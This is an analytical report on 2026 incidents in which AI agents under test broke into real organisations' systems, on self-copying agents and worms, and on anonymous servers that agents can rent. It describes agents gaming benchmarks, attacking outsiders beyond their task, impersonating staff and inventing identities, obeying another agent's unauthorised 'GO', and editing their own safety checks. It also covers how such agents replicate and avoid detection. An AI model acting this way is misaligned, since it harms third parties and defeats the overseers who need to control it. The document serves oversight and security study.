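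OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to the agents trying to cheat by looking for ExploitGym's answers on other people's servers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read the test's public code and believed they also had to show they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check this, so the extra attacks didn't improve the agents' scores.

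Some agents left after writing in their reasoning that the activity was plainly an attack on real infrastructure. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead when a second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July a different group responded to an outage the agents had caused but didn't realise what the board was for. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

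Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model, separated its test machines more strictly and paused some training. It now requires its stronger models' written reasoning to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors after studying this behaviour.

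The outside reviewers had six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, but their own report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the missed signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's cluster.

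### Access that testers left on by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, and the other two each involved a different one.

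All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet, and they used only basic hacking techniques.

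Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to go further into that company's systems. Its reasoning had noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
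- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model stopped, but it warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The models could easily have behaved differently because the exercises differed. The research model found a cloud account unrelated to its task, whereas Opus 4.7 found a company with the expected name.

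The six runs amount to 1 in 23,501. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that supply its tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another entry with an AI-generated summary, also reports a temporary halt to training and some reorganisation.

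Other developers had incidents in the same test environment. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed a company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access, but didn't name the company or say what had changed. According to the software company Hexnode's summary of OpenAI's account, an OpenAI model attacked a live website that had the same name as the fictional target, and used credentials associated with it. Google also traced an incident to a misconfigured test with an open connection, according to Tom's Guide.

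Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same problem, which came from a single test scenario. If so, counting the affected developers overstates the number of separate mistakes. But the three incidents Anthropic reported each involved a different scenario.

The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that the model had its target's internal addresses and that nothing told it to attack the real domain. Anthropic says that the instructions set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, but only Anthropic's explains how a model could treat a public website as part of the exercise. Irregular now plans to check for matching web addresses before each run, since someone can register a domain after the test's designers have chosen its name. It also wants better tools for reading logs, because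 ordinary security monitoring is of little use in a hacking test, where almost everything the agent does looks like an attack.

### 122 runs with internet access on purpose

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside these networks. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block requests for help with hacking.

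AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the task across 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people files and messages, some of which contained harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

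No agent tried to break out of its machine into AISI's other systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that some other attempts nearly succeeded, and failed because people were alert, not because of a technical barrier.

The rates depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
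| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 0.16 |

The overall rate of about 1 run in 12 doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had asked the agents to hack something, with the usual filters off, and hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task, though some agents went beyond it even when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

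The runs weren't independent either. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents built on what it left behind. If that agent had tried a different approach, the total might have been much lower.

AISI's 8.2% and Anthropic's 0.004% measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the task, even if it failed. Their models, tasks and instructions also differed. AISI now plans to limit internet access in its hacking tests, as it already did in its other tests, and to monitor the runs live.

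### An impossible mathematics task

A case from October 2026 is more relevant to ordinary agents, because the test wasn't about hacking. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents react when told never to stop or give up. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company told them to get the official answers to certain problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems didn't exist. The agents reportedly used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed this. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the safeguards built into Google's programming interface were on.

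On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrator logins and restricted test records. Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and set up a channel for the agents to message them. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, and in some messages they posed as Epoch AI employees. Some agents also tried a standard attack on the site's database. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents reached no private data.

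The next day Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the website. Several agents kept looking for the real one, and at least one obtained information from it despite new network restrictions. Trajectory Labs suspended its safety tests on 2 November. It says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but accepts that it should have asked Epoch AI's permission and added more protection. It now recommends full isolation even for tests unrelated to security.

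### Who noticed, and how fast

| Case | Attack began | First noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April, for the earliest | 23 July | Anthropic |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | AISI |
| Trajectory Labs' test | 20 October | 20 October | Epoch AI |

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

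Most targets had less warning. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July, more than two months after the earliest incident. The two it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. India's national cybersecurity agency reported a similar pattern on 15 October. According to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), AI developers had told the agency that agents under test had entered Indian organisations' systems and read business records without being detected by any of the organisations. The agency did not name the developers or the victims.

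AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for about three days, because AISI had general network monitoring but none specific to the test.

Third-party records suggest that the developers' accounts are incomplete. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public logs of a web security service. They found signs that agents had been using the service to get around network restrictions since at least 6 March 2026, as well as three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers link at least part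 of this activity to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's published timeline starts on 12 May, so if the March activity was also OpenAI's, its agents were reaching outside systems at least two months before that.

Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI has apologised for an agent's attack on an Australian government website, but doesn't name the site. It may be the health institute's website, which Cable and colleagues say was the target of a failed attempt on 20 and 21 June. Khaleej Times describes a hack, however, so these could be separate events.

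The full number of affected organisations is still unknown. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, and it later raised the figure to more than 100. That total includes cases where an agent only disrupted a website or left messages on a public wiki, without breaking in. METR counted 44 incidents involving the major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but that list includes faked results that harmed no outsider.

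### What this means for ordinary hosted agents

Most of these agents had instructions to hack something, and their developers had switched off protections that customers normally get. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Both companies are assessing their own products, but a lower risk in normal use is plausible, because an agent asked to design a web page has no reason to look for a way into a stranger's database. Criminals can still tell an agent to break into systems, as in Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

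The Trajectory Labs case is the main evidence that an agent with its normal safeguards may attack a stranger's website without being asked to hack. The agent's instructions were extreme, but an ordinary operator could write something similar out of impatience. Ordinary tasks can also be impossible, for instance when the data an operator wants is behind someone else's login. The OpenAI and AISI cases also involved tasks that were unsolvable or appeared to be. An operator can reduce this risk by stating which systems are off limits and telling the agent to stop and report when it gets stuck. Anthropic thinks that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its tests.

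Agents in everyday office work also go beyond their tasks, though less dramatically. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a programming assistant that needed one access token from a settings file. In 10 sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the company's passwords to an outside AI service. When the file was missing, it collected all the settings in the computer's environment instead, including more passwords. The finding comes from the security company NordLayer's own monitoring product, and the harm fell on the company using the assistant, not on outsiders.

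Rented servers also often have weaker limits than these tests did. OpenAI's agents had to get past a boundary to reach Hugging Face, but many self-hosted agents have unrestricted outbound access. An ordinary agent is probably much less likely to attack anyone, but if it does, there may be no barrier to stop it and no security team watching its traffic.

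## Can an agent copy itself to further machines?

An agent that breaks into a server can run commands there, but its program usually stays on the original machine, and shutting that machine down ends the attack. If the agent also installs a working copy of itself on the new server, somebody has to find and stop every copy. In 2026 two research teams showed that agents can copy themselves to machines the researchers had made easy to break into. Nobody appears to have documented an agent doing this on strangers' machines.

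### What a copy needs

Besides the agent's program and instructions, a working copy needs:

- another machine, which the agent either rents or breaks into
- access to that machine, such as a login or a flaw that lets the agent run commands
- a model, either through a credential for a paid model service or as a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- enough memory to hold the weights, if the copy runs the model itself
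- a process that keeps running after the agent disconnects, and preferably restarts after a crash

A copy of an agent that calls a commercial model is small and cheap to run. It can use the same key as the original and run on the kind of server that people rent for OpenClaw. The agent can't copy the model itself, because the weights stay on the servers of the company that runs it. That company can cancel the key, which stops every copy that depends on it. Keys stolen from other people would help the copies last longer, since the company would have to find and cancel each one.

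An agent can't yet realistically get around this by training a replacement. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for language models to reproduce and found that small ones can do it in principle. For a large model, teaching an offspring is still technically and economically infeasible.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's hardware. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the developer can't repair the copy's weaknesses either, and basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The hosting provider can still shut down the machine the copy runs on.

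Such a copy also needs expensive hardware. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, takes up about 119 GB, so it needs two 80 GB data-centre GPUs. Smaller models fit on one, but a typical small server for an OpenClaw agent has no GPU.

### Breaking in and installing a model

In May 2026 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research published the first of the two experiments, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a server and set up a working model there. Each target ran a web application with no defences and one planted, easily exploited flaw. The application also stored a login for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. In most runs, the agent and its target ran in containers on an isolated network.

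A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests. These are the results for the first target:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
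| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues' headline rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, since an attacker can remove refusals from an open-weight model, but the resulting rates would overstate how often a model would comply if somebody simply asked.

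The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of full copies of themselves. An agent installed by Opus 4.6 would be much less capable than Opus 4.6, and any further copying would depend on Qwen's lower success rate.

For many of the models, breaking into the target was easier than leaving a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, left 29 working copies in the 36 runs where it didn't refuse. Most of the improvement was in moving the weights and getting the model to run.

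Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, started each new round from one of them, and gave it a different flaw to exploit. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

They then ran a chain without these restarts on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the next machine, copied its weights and program there and started the copy, which did the same to the machine after that. The chain passed through all three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it. The machines had public addresses, so they weren't isolated like the containers. But the researchers controlled every machine, and a setting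 on each one directed the agent to the next target.

Air and colleagues describe one completed chain, which proves that repeated copying is possible. They give no success rate for it, so repeated copying may not be reliable. If each step had the 33% success rate from the table, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 attempts.

### A worm in a simulated company

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Most worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

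The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had given every machine at least one vulnerability and installed no antivirus, active firewall or other defensive software. They repeated the experiment 15 times, and each run lasted seven days.

| Average per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
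|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | – |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines with a running copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues write 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. It matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified, so the researchers probably used the wrong denominator.

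Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. But the worm kept trying, so a machine that resisted one copy could later be taken over by another. The worm also used flaws that became public after its model was trained. Given the published advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. An organisation that takes weeks to install updates would therefore be exposed to this kind of worm even if it had fixed every older flaw.

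The worm spread slowly, however, taking about five days to reach half the network. Its growth was roughly steady at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. By comparison, the WannaCry worm of 2017, which carried a ready-made attack, reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to narrow this gap.

### Where the copies got their model

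Guan and colleagues describe the worm as self-sustaining because it can run its model on the GPUs of machines it has taken over. In the main runs, the copies instead used a shared pool of 30 GPUs supplied by the researchers, who had too few to equip 15 networks. Each copy sent its requests back through the earlier copies to the first machine, which passed them to the pool.

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately on the network's five GPU machines and gave the agent administrator logins at the start. The agent installed the worm with a working local model in 22 of 32 attempts, and without a local model in 30 of 32. The experiments therefore covered each part of a self-sustaining worm, but the researchers don't report a run that combined them all.

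This also weakens their claim that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it. That may be true of the design, but in the main runs, disconnecting the first machine should have cut every copy off from the model.

### What the worm did without being asked

In two runs, the agent made its copy harder to remove, although nobody had asked it to and this didn't count towards success. In one, it registered the copy with the machine's service manager, which would restart the program if somebody stopped it. In the other, it created a scheduled task that kept relaunching the copy after its process had ended. The researchers removed both mechanisms when they found them.

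Guan and colleagues think the agent inferred these steps from its general goal of keeping a copy running. That is plausible, and persistence is also a common technique in the security material that models learn from. The agent's assigned job was to spread malware, so the two cases are weak evidence of how an agent asked to build a website would behave. They do show that an agent may leave behind things that weren't in its instructions.

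The agent also edited its own program when a safety check blocked it. It removed addresses from a list of forbidden targets, and in some early runs it deleted a check meant to stop the worm from starting outside a virtual machine. Neither change let it escape, because the researchers had put the barriers that contained it outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't reach them.

Another accident showed how hard it can be to remove every copy of a worm. The researchers had mistakenly included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread quickly. After 80 hours they tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. The researchers left this run out of their averages.

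### Progress on the separate skills

AISI tracks replication with RepliBench, which tests the skills involved separately. The original 2025 paper, *RepliBench*, covered obtaining money and computers, obtaining a model's weights, copying onto a new machine and staying there. It found that models at the time could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running. The paper concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

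AISI's December 2025 report gives results for 11 of the 20 test families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining computers and money and worst at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. AISI warns that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order, undetected.

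AISI doesn't appear to have published newer replication figures by late October 2026. Air and colleagues' results suggest that agents have since improved at one of the weak points, installing a working model, because Opus 4.6 did much better at it than Opus 4. The results provide much less evidence about keeping access, since the longest chain lasted under three hours.

The same researchers point out that the developers now give replication less weight in their own safety rules. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic dropped it from the capability thresholds for one of its main sets of safeguards.

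### How large are the remaining obstacles?

Air and colleagues argue that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release agents that copy themselves. The models and agent programs that completed their test are public, and one suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Guan and colleagues add that the operator of a worm that runs on stolen machines pays nothing for each new infection.

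Security professionals who spoke to TechTarget were less alarmed. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at the company TrustNet, said that a worm would find it harder to spread on real company networks than in a laboratory because of their inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools. He thought it far from certain that a similar worm would soon appear outside the laboratory, and expected attackers to use AI for individual parts of an attack first. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security assumed that somebody was already building such a worm but saw no need to panic. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports a similar division among experts.

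Much of the disagreement concerns obstacles that the experiments didn't test:

| Obstacle | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Assumed away: the prompt named it | Partly tested: the worm searched the network, but every machine was vulnerable |
| Breaking in | Tested on easy, planted flaws | Tested on a wide range of planted flaws |
| Finding a machine with a GPU | Assumed away: every target had one | Assumed away in the main runs, which used the shared pool |
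| Installing the model | Tested | Tested separately, with logins supplied |
| Avoiding detection | Not tested | Not tested |
| Paying for machines | Not tested | Not tested |
| Keeping copies running | Not tested beyond a few hours | Tested for seven days without active defenders |

**Payment** matters if the agent rents its machines, because an unpaid bill ends the rental. A single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour costs $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month, and the two that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs cost $3,600 to $5,760. An agent would have to earn or steal that amount every month for each copy. Identity checks are a weaker barrier than in the 2025 tests, because some companies now sell servers to agents without them.

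An agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to pay for them, but it has less choice of hardware. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years. Outsiders can't necessarily reach all of these, and nobody has published a count of GPU servers that are both exposed and vulnerable. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck. The worm's design reduces the problem by letting copies on small machines use a model running on one machine with a GPU, but this also makes many copies dependent on a few servers.

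The evidence is mixed on how easily such copying would be detected. Moving 119 GB in an hour requires about 260 megabits per second on average, and a model that suddenly occupies a server's GPUs is likely to slow down whatever the owner was running. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal at companies that work with AI. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. That median covers many kinds of intrusion, including ones that use little computing power and are easier to miss, so it may overstate how long a running model would go unnoticed.

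**Maintenance** is the least studied obstacle. Owners reinstall servers, change passwords and apply updates, and a copy that nobody looks after may break. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it stops working. Neither experiment can estimate that average for the internet, because the researchers chose how many vulnerable machines there were and did little to remove the copies.

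The experiments have largely shown that a current open-weight model can install itself on a poorly protected GPU server. They have not shown whether copies could spread faster than people would remove them. A criminal who can supply a list of targets and a few GPUs faces far fewer obstacles than an agent acting alone.

### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

Both teams had instructed their agents to copy themselves, so their results don't show how often an agent would do it unasked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested this more directly by giving agents routine jobs on a Kubernetes cluster, such as balancing load or keeping a service available, and recording whether they created more copies of themselves. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of pressure. But starting more copies of a program is a standard way to handle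 load on Kubernetes, so some of these agents may have chosen an ordinary solution. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had "not yet" found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

No public report appears to document an agent that copied itself, with its own model, across strangers' machines. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified AI worms as a new threat in October 2026, but the term can cover a laboratory demonstration or a forecast as well as a real outbreak. It can also refer to something simpler, such as the self-replicating prompt that researchers demonstrated in 2024, which spreads as text between AI email assistants. Such a worm needs no weights or GPU of its own because each victim's assistant already has a model.

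## Who can rent a machine for an agent, and how do criminals use it?

Renting a server is cheap, so someone who wants one usually doesn't need to break into someone else's. A large hosting provider typically asks for an email address and a payment card, and may send a code to the customer's phone. New customers start with low limits on how many machines they can run, and often have to request access to GPUs.

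These steps fall well short of a bank's identity check. The provider learns only that somebody controls a mailbox, a phone and a working card. But each of these takes money or effort to obtain, and a person who wants a thousand accounts has to obtain them many times over. The steps also stop honest agents, which have no phone or card of their own, and several companies now remove the steps to attract agents.

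### Servers for anyone with a wallet

The best-known of these companies is Conway, a project by the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description of its agent software, Conway offers Linux machines, domain names and access to leading models, with "No human account setup required." Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* adds that Conway does not require KYC ("know your customer"), the identity check that banks carry out.

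The payments use a protocol called x402. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment with its digital wallet's secret key, and an intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. The seller then delivers what the agent requested.

A stablecoin payment is normally final, whereas the owner of a stolen card can get the money back from the seller. A provider that takes cards therefore has a financial reason to find out who its customers are. That reason mostly disappears when customers pay in advance with stablecoins, although they can do just as much harm to other people.

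A person must install Conway's software and write the agent's first instructions, and usually puts money in its wallet. The agent has a shell and can open ports. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Its built-in rules forbid spam, fraud and breaking into other systems, and the software prevents the agent from editing them. But the code is open, so an operator who wants a criminal agent can delete the rules before starting it.

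### What have these agents earned?

Conway's landing page said of the first such agent, "It is running. It is earning," according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. There is little evidence that it was earning. In February 2026, TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* reported that Wen said thousands of agents were running and regularly checking for software updates. He was vague about which of them made money, and said that successful agents had reason to hide their methods. He also said that the agents used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes and that he had maxed out his own credit cards to supply more, so at least some of these supposedly self-funding agents depended on his money.

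The only detailed financial accounts show a loss. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0*, by vmxd, describes an agent that completed 276 goals in 14 days, at about 14 cents each. The project's slogan closely matches Conway's, so the agent probably ran Conway's software or a copy of it.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers its spending on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They accept that no fully self-supporting agent exists yet, and cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs. They expect self-support to become easier as models get cheaper, because an agent needs to be profitable at only one narrow kind of work. That work could be illegal, and they warn that an agent optimised for revenue may drift towards fraud if fraud pays better.

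It isn't clear whether Conway still rents out machines. Most public accounts of it date from the weeks after its launch in February 2026, and Bankless wrote at the time that nobody had verified that it could deliver at scale.

Data on x402 as a whole also suggest a small market. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days on Base, the blockchain where they measured x402, but these added up to only $639,049, or about 5 cents each. Many payments may not be purchases at all. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of payments on the same blockchain and sorted them by what the ledger could prove:

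| Type of payment | Share of 136.7 million payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: the money went back to the payer or circulated in a closed group | 21.2% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 63.8% |
| Neither of these could be shown | 15.0% |

The payments totalled $44.1 million. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of that to a service they could name, and up to $20.3 million might have been genuine. Both studies cover every kind of purchase, and neither includes a figure for spending on servers.

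### Other sellers

Conway has competitors, and some advertise anonymity more openly. prim-sh promises servers with public IP addresses and "No account, no email, no identity", and suggests that an agent could use one to install a copy of itself. AgentMetal advertises a Linux server within 60 seconds, paid for by stablecoin or card. The x402station listing *vpsagent.fly.dev* gives prices for a similar service, VpsAgent, starting at $0.50 for a small machine that lasts one to 24 hours and $9.99 for a server that lasts at least 30 days. These are the sellers' own claims, and x402station had first seen VpsAgent only three hours before it recorded the prices.

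An agent can also rent from mainstream providers through a reseller. Singularity Cloud's *x402 Compute* is an OpenClaw skill for renting machines from the hosting providers Vultr and DigitalOcean with stablecoins. If the reseller holds the account, a provider that receives a complaint about a machine can trace it to the reseller, which may know only the customer's wallet address. Thompson (2026), in *Sui, Alibaba Cloud Explore Stablecoin Payments for AI Agents*, reports that Alibaba Cloud is also looking into stablecoin payments but hasn't disclosed how it would handle compliance.

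A wallet's owner can still be traced, because the ledger is public and many exchanges that convert stablecoins into ordinary money check their customers' identity. The company that issues a stablecoin can also often freeze tokens. But an hour-long rental ends before a payment can be traced.

### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

Cloudflare requires neither payment nor an existing account, but it offers much less. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) introduced the feature on 19 June. If an agent without a login tries to publish a program, Cloudflare's command-line tool displays a message about the "--temporary" option. If the agent reruns the command with this option, it receives a temporary account, a key and a link for its operator. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that the operator has 60 minutes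 to open the link and attach the temporary account to a normal one, or Cloudflare deletes the temporary account. Willison (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, tried the feature with a small program that a model had written, and it worked.

The agent can publish a Worker, a program that runs on Cloudflare's own platform, along with resources such as databases. It doesn't get a Linux machine, so the feature is poorly suited to mining or running ordinary hacking tools, but a Worker can serve a fraudulent web page that can collect passwords within an hour. According to Copes in *Temporary Cloudflare accounts*, Cloudflare limits how fast anyone can create these accounts and first requires a proof of work, a calculation that takes little computing time once but adds up over thousands of attempts.

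### Mining on free trials

Much of the abuse of rented machines predates today's agents. Criminals have long opened trial accounts to mine cryptocurrency, a practice sometimes called freejacking. In October 2022, the security company Sysdig described an operation, PurpleUrchin, that spread its mining over free accounts at GitHub and the hosting companies Heroku and Buddy. In January 2023, researchers at Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts. At its peak, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, using software to solve the picture puzzles meant to keep programs out. It also used paid services without paying the bills.

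Sysdig estimated that mining one unit of the cryptocurrency Monero this way would cost the providers more than $100,000, at a time when the coin sold for around $150. Such mining is still profitable for criminals because somebody else pays for it.

PurpleUrchin needed only ordinary scripts. An agent could make the scheme easier to maintain, because a person has to repair a script when a provider redesigns its sign-up page, while an agent might work out the new page by itself. Requiring payment in advance largely prevents this kind of abuse, but has no effect on the others below.

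### Phishing pages and preview addresses

AI site builders let people describe a website in words, then generate and host it. In August 2025 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that every month since February it had found tens of thousands of malicious links to sites on one such builder, Lovable. In one campaign, criminals sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. The campaign's Lovable page showed visitors a puzzle, then redirected them to a fake Microsoft login page that stole their passwords and session data.

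A model presumably wrote many of these pages, but people planned the campaigns, and the page that stole the passwords came from an existing criminal kit. The builder mainly saved the criminals some work and gave them free hosting at a reputable web address.

Preview addresses are useful for the same reason. In August 2024 Proofpoint described criminals who used Cloudflare's quick tunnels, which don't require an account, to deliver malware that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. They could create a new address whenever they needed one and discard it afterwards. Proofpoint didn't report that an agent took part, but an agent could create and replace addresses without supervision.

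### Attack traffic from rented servers

In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running Anonymous Sudan, a group that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They attributed more than 35,000 attacks to the group and its customers. The security company CrowdStrike partly credited the group's success to its attack system, which ran on rented servers with fast connections instead of the hijacked home devices that many similar groups use.

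This case didn't involve agents either. The OpenClaw traffic that DataDome found may have come from hijacked servers, so it isn't firm evidence that criminals rent machines for agents.

### Developer tunnels on hacked machines

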